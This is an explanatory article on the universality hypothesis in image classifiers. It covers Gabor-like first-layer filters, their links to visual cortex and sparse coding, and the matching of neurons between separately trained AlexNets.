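# Curve detectors, Gabor filters and the origin of the universality claim in vision networks

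## Neurons, features and what it would mean for two networks to share them

The universality hypothesis is that artificial neural networks trained separately from different random starting weights develop the same features, with the same circuits between them. It grew out of research on image classifiers, programs that take in a photograph and return a guess at what it shows. The first layer of almost every classifier ends up full of small edge filters that look much alike from one classifier to the next. The hypothesis extends that observation to later layers, where such similarity can't be taken for granted. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what "the same" means, and defining that requires some knowledge of how a classifier works.

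### From pixels to neurons

Two classifiers appear often in this research. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described the first, now called AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the training set for its 2012 contest held 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. According to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, an ensemble of seven such networks cut the contest's error rate from 26.2% to 15.3%. An error means that the right label is missing from the program's top five guesses. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) set a new record with GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that interpretability researchers usually call InceptionV1.

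A layer takes in a grid of numbers and puts out another grid. The input to AlexNet's first layer is the photograph, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The layer has 96 filters, each a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. To apply a filter at one spot, the program multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products, plus a constant. It then moves the filter four pixels along (the stride) and repeats the sum until it has covered the image. This process is called convolution. One filter's outputs over all its positions make up a channel, which is roughly a map of where the filter's pattern appears in the image.

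In *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early attempt to compare separately trained networks, Li, Yosinski and colleagues used a version of AlexNet whose first layer has 96 channels, each a 55 × 55 map. The channels hold 290,400 numbers, but only about 35,000 weights produce them, because each channel applies the same filter at every position. Separate weights for each position would number roughly 105 million, more than the 60 million in the whole of AlexNet.

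The word "neuron" is used in different ways. Krizhevsky and colleagues counted every position of every channel as a separate neuron, which gave AlexNet hundreds of thousands. Most later work on the insides of these networks counts a whole channel, meaning one filter applied across the image, as one neuron. By that count, which is the useful one for comparing networks, AlexNet's first layer has 96 neurons.

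The weighted sum then passes through a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(*x*) = max(*x*, 0). A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so without something like the ReLU in between, 22 layers could compute only what a single layer can.

The second layer applies filters to the 96 channels, just as the first applied them to the three colours. In Li and colleagues' version, each second-layer neuron has 5 × 5 × 96 = 2,400 weights, so it can respond to arrangements of first-layer patterns, such as two edges meeting at a corner. Most layers in InceptionV1 apply filters of several sizes (1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5) side by side and stack the resulting channels. Two of the early ones, mixed3a with 256 neurons and mixed3b with 480, contain the detectors that much of the universality debate has been about.

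The receptive field of a neuron is the patch of the image whose pixels can affect its value at one position. For AlexNet's first layer that is 11 pixels across, the width of the filter. It grows with depth, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the rule for a network with a single path through it:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1)\,\prod_{i<l} s_i$$

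Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. The product of the earlier strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions, so the same filter covers much more of the image deep in the network than near the bottom. AlexNet also has pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window and have a stride of 2. The first pooling layer adds 2 × 4 pixels and brings the field to 19; the second convolution adds 4 × 8 and brings it to 51. By the last pooling layer it is 195. Where paths run in parallel, the widest one determines the field's size. The filter sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list give 59 pixels for mixed3a and 91 for mixed3b, in an image 224 pixels wide.

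Those figures are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel's influence follows a bell curve over the receptive field, and that only a fraction of the theoretical field has much influence.

### Features, directions and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron to one orientation. A full circle of that radius is about 120 pixels across and the receptive field is only 91, so each neuron can respond only to an arc. For one of these neurons, the feature is "there is a curve here, bulging up and to the left", and the neuron's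 activity measures it.

Sometimes a combination of neurons detects a feature that no single neuron does. For example, one neuron might respond to vertical edges with the dark side on the left, and another to vertical edges with the dark side on the right. Their sum detects vertical edges in general, which neither neuron does alone. A weighted combination of a layer's neurons is called a direction, because the layer's activity can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A single neuron is also a direction, the one along its own axis.

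Directions matter because a single neuron can respond to several different things. InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. In a layer called mixed4c, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars. Earlier window detectors excite it when windows appear in the upper part of its filter, and wheel detectors excite it when wheels appear in the lower part. A small grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects one convolutional neuron to another, so a person can see the circuit's layout by looking at the weights.

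### Why the weights of two runs do not line up

Before training, the weights are random numbers. AlexNet's came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. Training then adjusts the weights, one batch of photographs at a time, towards values that give fewer wrong labels. Two runs that differ only in their seed, the random starting point, have the same design and the same photographs but different initial weights. Li and colleagues trained four copies of their AlexNet from four seeds. All four did about equally well, labelling between 58.65% and 58.84% of test photographs correctly at the first guess.

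We can't tell whether two networks learned the same things by subtracting one's weights from the other's, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights without changing what the network computes. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first measures *h*, the strength of any horizontal edge in a patch, and the second measures *v*, the strength of any vertical edge. A neuron in the next layer computes 3*h* + *v*, so its weights are 3 and 1. If we swap the two neurons along with their outgoing weights, the layer lists *v* first and *h* second, and the next neuron's weights become 1 and 3, but its output is still 3*h* + *v*.

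This is called permutation symmetry. The neurons of a layer can be put in any order without changing the network's output, as long as their outgoing weights move with them. The 96 neurons of AlexNet's first layer have about 10<sup>150</sup> possible orders. Random initialisation makes no order more likely than another, so there is no particular reason to expect neuron 12 of one run to resemble neuron 12 of the next. Averaging the weights of two runs fails for the same reason. The average of the two toy networks has two identical neurons, each measuring half of *h* + *v* with an outgoing weight of 2, so it outputs 2*h* + 2*v*, which is a different function.

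In a plain ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore compared neurons by their responses. They ran the same photographs through both networks and computed the correlation between the responses of each pair of neurons, which does not depend on the neurons' order or scale.

### Three grades of likeness

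Two layers are alike in the strictest sense when they have the **same neurons**. This means that, after some reordering, every neuron in one layer has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same things with the same relative strength. The two swapped toy networks meet this definition.

Two layers can also span the **same subspace** with different neurons. Network A is the toy network from before, with neurons *h* and *v*. Network B has one neuron that computes *p* = *h* + *v*, the total amount of edge, and another that computes *q* = *h* − *v*, the excess of horizontal over vertical. Its next layer computes 2*p* + *q*. If we ignore the ReLU for now, the two networks give the same answer on every input, because 2(*h* + *v*) + (*h* − *v*) = 3*h* + *v*.

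| Input (*h*, *v*) | A's neurons | B's neurons | A's output | B's output | B's output with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, −1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

No reordering turns B's neurons into A's. If *h* and *v* vary independently and by equal amounts, each neuron of B has a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with both neurons of A, so there is no good way to pair them. B still contains all the information in A, since *h* is half of *p* + *q* and *v* is half of *p* − *q*. Someone who examined B one neuron at a time would report that it has no detector for horizontal edges, but would easily find one by looking at directions instead.

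Li and colleagues suggest a variant in which the number of neurons also differs. One network might cover the range of human faces with six filters and another with five. Five of the six would have reasonable matches in the other network, and the sixth would be paired with something almost unrelated.

The last column of the table shows why individual neurons matter. *h* and *v* are never negative, so a ReLU does not change network A. In network B, it sets *q* to zero whenever the vertical edge is stronger, which makes the output wrong. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on a real network, a small classifier with 92% accuracy. They mixed the neurons of its first layer by a random rotation just before the ReLU, froze that layer, retrained everything after it, and then did the same with the next layer. Later layers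 could undo the rotation in a purely linear network, but retraining could not undo it here, and the error rose about as much as when the early layers kept random, untrained weights. The damage was smaller in the first few layers and grew with depth.

The ReLU makes some sets of neurons much worse than others but still leaves many workable ones. For example, adding a third neuron, *v* − *h*, with an outgoing weight of −1 to network B makes its output right again on both inputs. This fits Brown and colleagues' results, in which an arbitrary rotation ruined the network, but networks trained from different seeds did not learn one common set of neurons.

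The remaining grade is the **same circuit**, meaning the same weights between the same features. Two networks can share a feature but build it differently. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. Olah and colleagues traced it back to two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other and merge only at the end. They point out that a network could use a much cruder method, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout regardless of where the parts are. That network would also have a dog-head neuron, and the two neurons might correlate very well on ordinary photographs, but their circuits would have little in common.

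Two networks can also share a circuit when their neurons don't match, though the circuit is then much harder to find. In network B, one unit of *h* adds 1 to *p* and 1 to *q*, so it adds 2 + 1 = 3 to the output. One unit of *v* adds 1 to *p* and subtracts 1 from *q*, so it adds 2 − 1 = 1. The feature-to-feature weights are therefore 3 and 1, the same as in network A.

### What the hypothesis asks for

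Universality is the last of three claims about neural networks that Olah and colleagues make in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They treat features as directions in general, and as single neurons only in convenient cases, so two networks with the same subspaces but different neurons could still satisfy the claim. It is otherwise stronger than the older idea of convergent learning, by which Li and colleagues meant that separately trained networks arrive at similar individual features or similar subspaces. That idea did not include circuits, and their experiments compared networks of a single design trained from different seeds. Both *Zoom In* and Brown and colleagues treat "universality" and "convergent learning" as synonyms, which makes it easy to take evidence for shared subspaces as evidence for shared circuits.

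Universality matters in practice because it determines how far knowledge of one network applies to others. Olah and colleagues report spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, and say they had still only begun to understand that one model. If universality holds in its strongest form, the results could be collected in something like a periodic table of visual features, and researchers studying a new network could start by looking for the features already listed. Brown and colleagues note that much work on toy models relies on the same hope, that methods and findings from small networks will scale to larger ones. If the hypothesis is mostly false, researchers will have to study each network separately. Olah and colleagues thought it would then be sensible to pick a handful of models that matter to society and hope that they stop changing every year. They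 also considered intermediate possibilities, in which some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn the others from scratch for each model.

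## Gabor filters in the visual cortex and in the first layer of image classifiers

Many of the edge filters in a classifier's first layer closely resemble Gabor functions. A Gabor function is a set of parallel stripes that fade with distance from a centre. Neuroscientists were already using Gabor functions in the 1980s to describe cells in the visual cortex of cats, so similar filters have been found in brains and in programs that otherwise have very little in common. This similarity has several explanations, which matter for universality because some apply only to a network's first layer.

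### The Gabor function

The usual formula is

$$g(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x'^2 + \gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda} + \psi\right)$$

with $x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$ and $y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$. The cosine draws the stripes, and the exponential is a bell-shaped envelope that fades them out.

The angle $\theta$ rotates the whole pattern, so that $x'$ measures distance across the stripes and $y'$ measures distance along them. The wavelength $\lambda$ is the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the envelope. The aspect ratio $\gamma$ sets the envelope's shape, which is round at $\gamma = 1$ and twice as long along the stripes as across them at $\gamma = 0.5$. The phase $\psi$ shifts the stripes relative to the envelope. At $\psi = 0$ a bright stripe lies in the middle with a dark one on each side,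 which matches a bright line. At $\psi = 90°$ one side of the middle is bright and the other dark, which matches an edge.

In *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, Morita and Okuno (2026) put fixed Gabor filters in front of several classifiers. They leave out $\gamma$, so the filters' envelopes are round. The filters come in two sizes, with wavelengths of 5.66 and 8 pixels. Because $\sigma$ scales with the wavelength, both sizes have the same number of stripes.

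For example, on a single row of pixels across the stripes, with $\sigma = 2$, $\lambda = 4$ and $\psi = 0$, the formula reduces to $\exp(-x^2/8)\cos(\pi x/2)$.

| Distance from centre (pixels) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 1 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight | 1 | 0 | −0.61 | 0 | 0.14 |

When a bright line, one pixel wide and parallel to the stripes, moves across a black background, the response at each position is the weight under the line. This is 1 at the centre, 0 one pixel away, −0.61 at two pixels, 0 at three and 0.14 at four. After the ReLU, the neuron responds strongly to a centred line, weakly to one four pixels off, and not at all to lines one to three pixels off. A line perpendicular to the stripes has little effect because it crosses bright and dark stripes whose weights almost cancel. The weights along the whole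 row add up to about 0.04, so an evenly lit surface also has little effect.

A neuron this sensitive to position isn't much use alone, but a second filter with $\psi = 90°$ responds at the positions the first one misses. Its weights are −0.88 and 0.88 at one pixel to either side of the centre, where the original filter has zeros. Squaring the two responses and adding them gives $\exp(-x^2/4)$, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0.78 to 0.37 as the line moves one and then two pixels from the centre. The combined response measures how much of a line there is at this orientation and changes only gradually with the line's position.

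### Simple cells

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found the biological version in anaesthetised cats, in the primary visual cortex, which is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In 1959 they reported that many cells there responded poorly to diffuse light but fired vigorously when a bar of light appeared at a particular angle and place. In 1962 they divided the cells into two types. A simple cell has separate, adjacent regions where light excites or inhibits it, so the bar it will respond to can be predicted from a map of those regions. A complex cell also responds best to one angle, but it keeps responding when the bar shifts position, much like the squared pair above.

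The map of a simple cell is in effect a set of filter weights. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) lists later reports of Gabor-like cells in monkeys and mice as well as cats.

Stjepan Marčelja proposed the Gabor function as a description of simple cells in 1980. John Daugman extended it to two dimensions in 1985 and gave a reason why such a filter might be a good one. A filter that locates a pattern precisely has to be vague about the pattern's spatial frequency (how many stripes fit into a given distance), and the reverse is also true. In one dimension the limit is

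$$\Delta x \,\Delta u \ge \frac{1}{4\pi}$$

where $\Delta x$ is the filter's spread in position and $\Delta u$ its spread in frequency. A sinusoid under a Gaussian envelope reaches this limit exactly, provided that we treat the $\psi = 0$ and $\psi = 90°$ versions as the two halves of one complex-valued filter. The spread in position is then $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$ and the spread in frequency is $1/(2\sqrt{2}\pi\sigma)$. For the worked example that makes 1.4 pixels and 0.056 cycles per pixel. Daugman showed that two-dimensional Gabor functions reach the corresponding limit for position, frequency and orientation together.

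Judson Jones and Larry Palmer tested the proposal on real cells in 1987. They mapped the receptive fields of simple cells in cats by flashing small bright and dark spots, then fitted a Gabor function to each map by least squares. The remaining errors had no spatial structure and were statistically indistinguishable from random noise. Jones and Palmer also estimated the Gabor function's parameters from the cells' responses to gratings. The two sets of estimates agreed well for most parameters, as they should if a simple cell is roughly a linear filter.

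This is good evidence that Gabor functions describe simple cells well, but weaker evidence for Daugman's explanation. The function has eight adjustable parameters, including position and overall strength, and other striped blobs with soft edges would fit noisy recordings nearly as well. A good fit also doesn't show what produced the filters.

### Sparse coding of natural images

Bruno Olshausen and David Field offered an explanation in 1996 that starts from the images. They looked for a set of patterns $\phi_i$ that would add up to small patches of natural photographs, with as few patterns as possible in use for any one patch. Each patch $I$ gets a coefficient $a_i$ for each pattern, and the program minimises

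$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \beta\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The squared term is the error in rebuilding the patch. $S$ is a penalty on the coefficients, such as $|a_i|$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. If two descriptions rebuild a patch equally well, one with a single coefficient of 1 and the other with two coefficients of 0.71, their total penalties under $|a_i|$ are 1 and 1.42, so the description with one pattern is preferred.

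The program alternates between finding the best coefficients for a batch of patches, with the patterns held fixed, and adjusting the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. It also has to keep the patterns from growing, because bigger patterns would allow smaller coefficients and cut the penalty without making the code sparser. Olshausen and Field started the program from random patterns and gave it no labels or information about brains. It produced localised stripes at many orientations and several scales, very like the maps of simple cells.

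The sparsity penalty makes the learned patterns local. Without it, the patterns that give the least error are the principal components of the patches, along which the patches vary most. For photographs these are stripes that fill the whole patch, because the average relation between two pixels depends on the distance between them and hardly at all on where they are. Averages over pairs of pixels are the same for a photograph and a cloudy texture with the same mix of coarse and fine detail, but only the photograph has edges. At an edge, stripes of many different widths line up in one place, so a code needs many full-patch stripes to describe it but only one or two local ones.

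Something like universality can be proved for sparse coding. Marchetti and colleagues point to earlier theorems that give conditions under which the method recovers the patterns that generated the data. When those conditions hold, the data determine the result, whatever the starting point.

### What symmetry can prove

Marchetti and colleagues give a different explanation that does not use image statistics. They prove that if a network's output stays the same under a group of transformations of its input, then under certain conditions its weights must be the harmonics of that group. For shifts, the harmonics are sinusoids.

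The simplest case is a ring of $d$ pixels, where a pattern that leaves at one end comes back at the other. A neuron has complex weights $w(0), \ldots, w(d-1)$, and its output is the squared absolute value of the weighted sum. If shifting the image doesn't change the output, then shifting the weights doesn't either, since one shift undoes the other. The theorem requires that two sets of weights of equal size can give the same function only if they differ by a unitary factor, which here means a complex number of absolute value 1. So a shift of one pixel can do no more than multiply all the weights by some constant $c$ of that kind. After $d$ shifts the weights are back where they began, which means that $c^d = 1$. The only weights that behave like this are

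$$w(g) = u\,e^{-2\pi i k g/d}$$

for some whole number $k$ and some nonzero constant $u$. With $d = 4$, $k = 1$ and $u = 1$, the real parts are 1, 0, −1, 0, which is the cosine row of the worked example with no envelope. The imaginary parts are the same stripes moved by a quarter of a wavelength, and the squared absolute value adds the two squares, just as the pair of Gabor filters did.

The full theorem covers any finite group. When the order of the transformations matters, as it does with rotations and reflections together, the harmonics are matrices instead of single numbers. If the weights are also orthogonal, the whole layer computes the complete Fourier transform on the group, apart from a constant factor for each neuron (or a matrix factor where the harmonics are matrices).

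Marchetti and colleagues extend the result to the first layer of a deep network, under further conditions. The first layer must have complex weights, and different neurons must have orthogonal weights. The activation function must be smooth, and a certain second derivative of it must be nonzero at the origin. Near the origin, the rest of the network must act as a weighted sum with distinct, nonzero weights.

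AlexNet fits this description poorly. Its weights are real numbers, its activation function has a kink at zero, and a shifted photograph loses material at one edge and gains new material at the other. Marchetti and colleagues also acknowledge that harmonics fill the whole input, while Gabor filters are localised. The theorem therefore accounts for the cosine in the Gabor function but not its Gaussian envelope. They suspect that a theory of local symmetries could explain the envelope, but they haven't worked one out. The theorem also describes networks that are already invariant and doesn't establish whether training produces them.

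### AlexNet's filters and the transfer experiment

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet only to label images correctly, without rewarding sparseness or invariance. They still found stripes of many widths and orientations among its 96 first-layer filters, along with coloured blobs. They split the network across two graphics processors, with 48 of these filters on each. The filters on one processor were mostly insensitive to colour, while those on the other were mostly specific to it. This happened on every run, whatever the initial weights, though which processor had the colour-specific filters could vary.

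Gabor functions alone seem to be enough for the first layer of an image classifier. In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019), networks whose first-layer filters had to be Gabor functions came close to the accuracy of standard networks on several datasets and sometimes exceeded it.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, observe that Gabor filters and colour blobs appear with many datasets and training objectives, including some that use no labels. They add that researchers who see anything else in the first layer suspect badly chosen settings or a bug. This may make the pattern look a little more consistent than it is, since those researchers are likely to change the settings and train again.

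Their experiment measured how general each layer is. They split the 1,000 ImageNet categories at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 photographs in each, and trained an eight-layer network much like AlexNet on each half. Then they copied the first *n* layers of network A, froze them, added new, randomly initialized layers on top and trained those on B. If the new network does as well as one trained on B from the start, the copied layers are general, at least for B.

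Accuracy could also drop because neurons in neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training. New upper layers might fail to recover that arrangement even if the frozen features suit the task perfectly. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues also froze the first *n* layers of network B and retrained the rest on B's original task.

Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy slipped slightly with three frozen layers and more clearly with four to seven. The control networks also lost accuracy, mainly with four or five frozen layers, and had nearly recovered by six. So the loss came mostly from broken co-adaptation in layers 3 to 5, and mostly from features specific to the original task in layers 6 and 7.

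Features also transferred less well between less similar tasks. A random split of ImageNet leaves about half of its cat species on each side, so Yosinski and colleagues made a second split that separated 551 categories of man-made things from 449 of natural ones. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by 25% on this split, compared with 8% on the random one.

The experiment tested whether network A's filters are useful for task B. They are, but B might still have learned different filters that work equally well, so the result doesn't prove that all networks share their first two layers. The experiment does show that, for this design, not just any filters would work. When Yosinski and colleagues froze random, untrained filters instead, accuracy fell quickly over the first two layers and was close to chance from the third.

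### How much the labels matter

*What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) reports evidence against the idea that networks converge on Gabor filters because they are the best filters for recognising objects.

To compare whole layers, they measured how sensitive a set of filters is, on average, to each principal component of the image patches. For photographs, the components run roughly from coarse patterns to fine ones. These sensitivities form the layer's energy profile, which is nearly flat before training and peaks at intermediate scales afterwards. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide, the profiles of networks trained from different seeds had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation between two different designs, VGG11 and ResNet18, was 0.87.

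Chowers and Weiss then trained networks on random labels, which contain no information about objects, so the networks could only memorise them. The profiles still had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with those from networks trained on true labels. When they froze random filters in the first layer of deep VGG networks and trained the rest, performance on CIFAR-10 hardly changed.

That last finding seems to contradict the random-filter result of Yosinski and colleagues, probably in large part because random filters discard much more of the input in AlexNet than in Chowers and Weiss's CIFAR-10 network. Each filter in the CIFAR-10 network covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, and the layer has 64 filters. Sixty-four random sums of 27 numbers lose almost no information, so later layers can recover it. Each AlexNet filter takes in 363 numbers and there are only 96 filters, so random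 filters lose most of the information in the patch. Depth may also matter. When Morita and Okuno trained networks on objects photographed from one distance and tested them at others, their best set of Gabor filters raised AlexNet's average accuracy from 61.9% to 68.6%, while the much deeper ResNet18 gained only about two points.

If the labels aren't responsible, the photographs and the training method must be. Chowers and Weiss worked out the profile for a simple network with no ReLU, on the assumption that labels are uncorrelated with any single component. After $t$ training steps of size $\eta$, the sensitivity to component $i$ is proportional to

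$$e_i \propto \frac{1 - (1 - \eta s_i^2)^t}{s_i}$$

plus a small remnant of the initial weights, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the patches along that component. Take $\eta = 0.01$ and $t = 100$. A coarse pattern with $s = 3$ gets 0.33, an intermediate one with $s = 1$ gets 0.63 and a fine one with $s = 0.1$ gets 0.10, which reproduces the peak in the middle. Training picks up strong patterns first and then scales them down towards $1/s_i$, which evens out their strengths, and it hasn't yet got to the weak ones. Engineers call this evening-out whitening.

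The formula fits real networks well, with correlations of 0.90 on ImageNet and 0.94 on CIFAR-10. Chowers and Weiss also broke its main assumption by giving the CIFAR-10 images new labels that depended on the strength of one component. The profiles for true and random labels then had a correlation of about zero. So the labels can shape the first layer, but ordinary object categories are almost uncorrelated with the components of small patches.

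A shared energy profile is weak evidence for universality. The profile stays the same if we mix the filters with each other by any rotation, so two layers with identical profiles may have no neurons in common. It is also not evidence for Gabor filters over other filters with the same average sensitivities.

### Small images and small filters

The first layer doesn't always contain Gabor filters. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained small networks with three convolutional layers on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, using backpropagation (the standard training method) and three alternatives modelled more closely on the brain. In every network, including the untrained ones, the first-layer filters were patches of opposing colours instead of oriented stripes. He has since added a note that the result in the title, which concerns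 similarity to human brain scans rather than the filters, depends on choices in the analysis.

Leutenegger also gave each filter a Gabor score, the highest peak in its frequency spectrum divided by the average. The score was 1.99 ± 0.52 after backpropagation and 1.73 ± 0.45 without training, with the other methods in between or level with the untrained networks. The difference of 0.26 is only about half a standard deviation. The score is crude, because a stripe pattern with no envelope would also score well, but the pictures of the filters are consistent with it. The network trained by backpropagation nevertheless labelled 75% of test images correctly, so useful classification can't require Gabor filters.

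Filter size is one likely reason for results like this. The worked example needs nine pixels to show its central stripe, the two dark flanks and the faint outer stripes, so it fits within AlexNet's 11-pixel filters. Many networks for small images use filters only three pixels wide. Cropped to that width, the example has weights of 0, 1, 0, so it loses its dark flanks and measures only the brightness of one pixel. A three-pixel filter can still detect an edge, but it has no room for stripes that fade out gradually. Using wider filters isn't an easy fix on CIFAR-10, because an 11-pixel filter would span a third of the image.

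The data may matter just as much. AlexNet trained on 150 times as many photographs, each with far more detail. Leutenegger kept the dataset and the design fixed, so his experiment can't separate the effects of filter size, image size and the number of examples. Chowers and Weiss's energy profiles show that training on CIFAR-10 can change a first layer in a consistent way even with 3 × 3 filters. The evidence therefore supports the claim that networks learn Gabor filters when they have fairly wide filters and train on many detailed photographs, but not the broader claim that all networks do.

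### A layer that reads pixels

The first layer is also a special case because its inputs are the same in every network. Pixels and their color channels come in a fixed order, so the permutation problem affects only the layer's outputs. We can display a first-layer filter as a small picture and compare it by eye with one from another network. Before the ReLU, the layer's output is a weighted sum of pixels, which is why the theory of Chowers and Weiss can explain so much using only the statistics of image patches.

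The explanations based on image statistics don't automatically carry over to the second layer. Its inputs are the outputs of learned neurons, whose order differs from run to run and whose statistics depend on what the first layer learned, whereas photographs have the same statistics no matter who trains on them. Researchers therefore have to test later layers directly to find out whether they also converge.

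## Convergent learning: matching neurons between independently trained networks

In 2015, Li and colleagues ran one of the first direct tests of the later layers, using their four versions of AlexNet trained from different seeds. The networks are almost equally accurate, so the question is whether they use the same neurons.

In three of the original AlexNet's five convolutional layers, a neuron could receive input only from neurons on its own graphics processor. Li and colleagues removed this restriction, so any groups of neurons they found would come from training and not from the hardware.

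### Correlating every pair of neurons

They ran the whole ImageNet validation set through each network and recorded the activity of every neuron. Each position of a neuron in each photograph counts as a separate observation. For neuron $i$ in network $n$ and neuron $j$ in the same layer of network $m$, the correlation is

$$c_{ij}^{(n,m)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_i^{(n)} - \mu_i^{(n)})(X_j^{(m)} - \mu_j^{(m)})\big]}{\sigma_i^{(n)}\,\sigma_j^{(m)}}$$

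Here $X$ is a neuron's activity, $\mu$ its average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all observations. A correlation of 1 means that the two neurons' activities rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Each pair of networks has 9,216 correlations for the 96 neurons of the first layer, conv1, and 147,456 for the 384 neurons of conv4.

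Dividing by the standard deviations removes differences in scale, which can be large. In conv2, one network has a neuron for horizontal lines with an average activity of 121.8. Similar neurons in two of the other networks average about 27.

Correlation can miss nonlinear relations, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with mutual information. This measures how much knowing one neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about another's, whatever the shape of the relation. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in conv1 stayed the same. Two neurons that agree on ordinary photographs could still detect different features, and neither measure can rule this out. Researchers have nevertheless kept using pairwise correlation, and later applied it to copies of the language model GPT-2.

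### Two ways of choosing partners

There are two natural ways to pair the neurons using the table. In semi-matching, each neuron in the first network is paired with the neuron in the second that it correlates with most strongly, even if that neuron already has a partner. In one-to-one matching, each neuron can have only one partner, and an algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total correlation.

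Suppose that two networks have three neurons each, with these correlations:

| | Network 2, neuron A | Network 2, neuron B | Network 2, neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, neuron 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Network 1, neuron 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Network 1, neuron 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Semi-matching pairs neurons 1 and 2 with A and neuron 3 with B, leaving C unmatched. The correlations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8. One-to-one matching can't pair both neurons 1 and 2 with A. Its best assignment pairs 1 with A, 2 with C and 3 with B, for a total of 1.8 and an average of 0.6. Neuron 2's correlation is then only 0.2. Pairing it with B instead would raise that to 0.3, but neuron 3 would have to be paired with C, and its correlation would fall from 0.7 to 0.4.

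Network 2 represents neuron 2's feature well, but in a neuron that already has a partner, so the one-to-one result alone would wrongly suggest that network 2 never learned the feature. Li and colleagues give the example of six face filters in one network and five in another. By clustering the neurons, they also found a real case, in which four neurons in one network and three in another respond to green objects.

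For most neurons the two methods chose the same partner, particularly where the correlation was high. Where they chose differently, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. But some neurons had no good partner under either method. Even with semi-matching, the correlations in conv1 ran from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, and the deeper layers were worse:

| Layer | Neurons | Share with no partner above 0.5 |
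|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

In conv4, that leaves only about 30 of 384 neurons with a partner. The threshold is also low, because a neuron with a correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variance in its partner's activity.

Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features and that each also has rarer features of its own. The table fits that conclusion, but it would also fit two networks whose neurons differ but span exactly the same subspaces. In the toy networks *h*, *v* and *p*, *q* described earlier, no correlation is above 0.71, although both networks span the same subspace.

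### Predicting one neuron from several

To separate these possibilities, Li and colleagues let several neurons in one network predict a single neuron in the other. They trained a mapping layer, a square table of weights $W$ that turns the activities $X$ of one network into estimates of the activities $Y$ of the other, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Y - WX \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|$$

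The first term is the prediction error. The second is a sparsity penalty like the one in Olshausen and Field's program, which pushes most of the weights to zero. A large $\lambda$ limits each prediction to very few neurons, while $\lambda = 0$ lets it use the whole layer. If a prediction requires the whole layer, the networks share at most a large subspace. If a few neurons are enough, the networks share many small subspaces, and single neurons are closely related to neurons in the other network.

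These are the average errors for some of the penalties that they tried:

| Layer | No penalty | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
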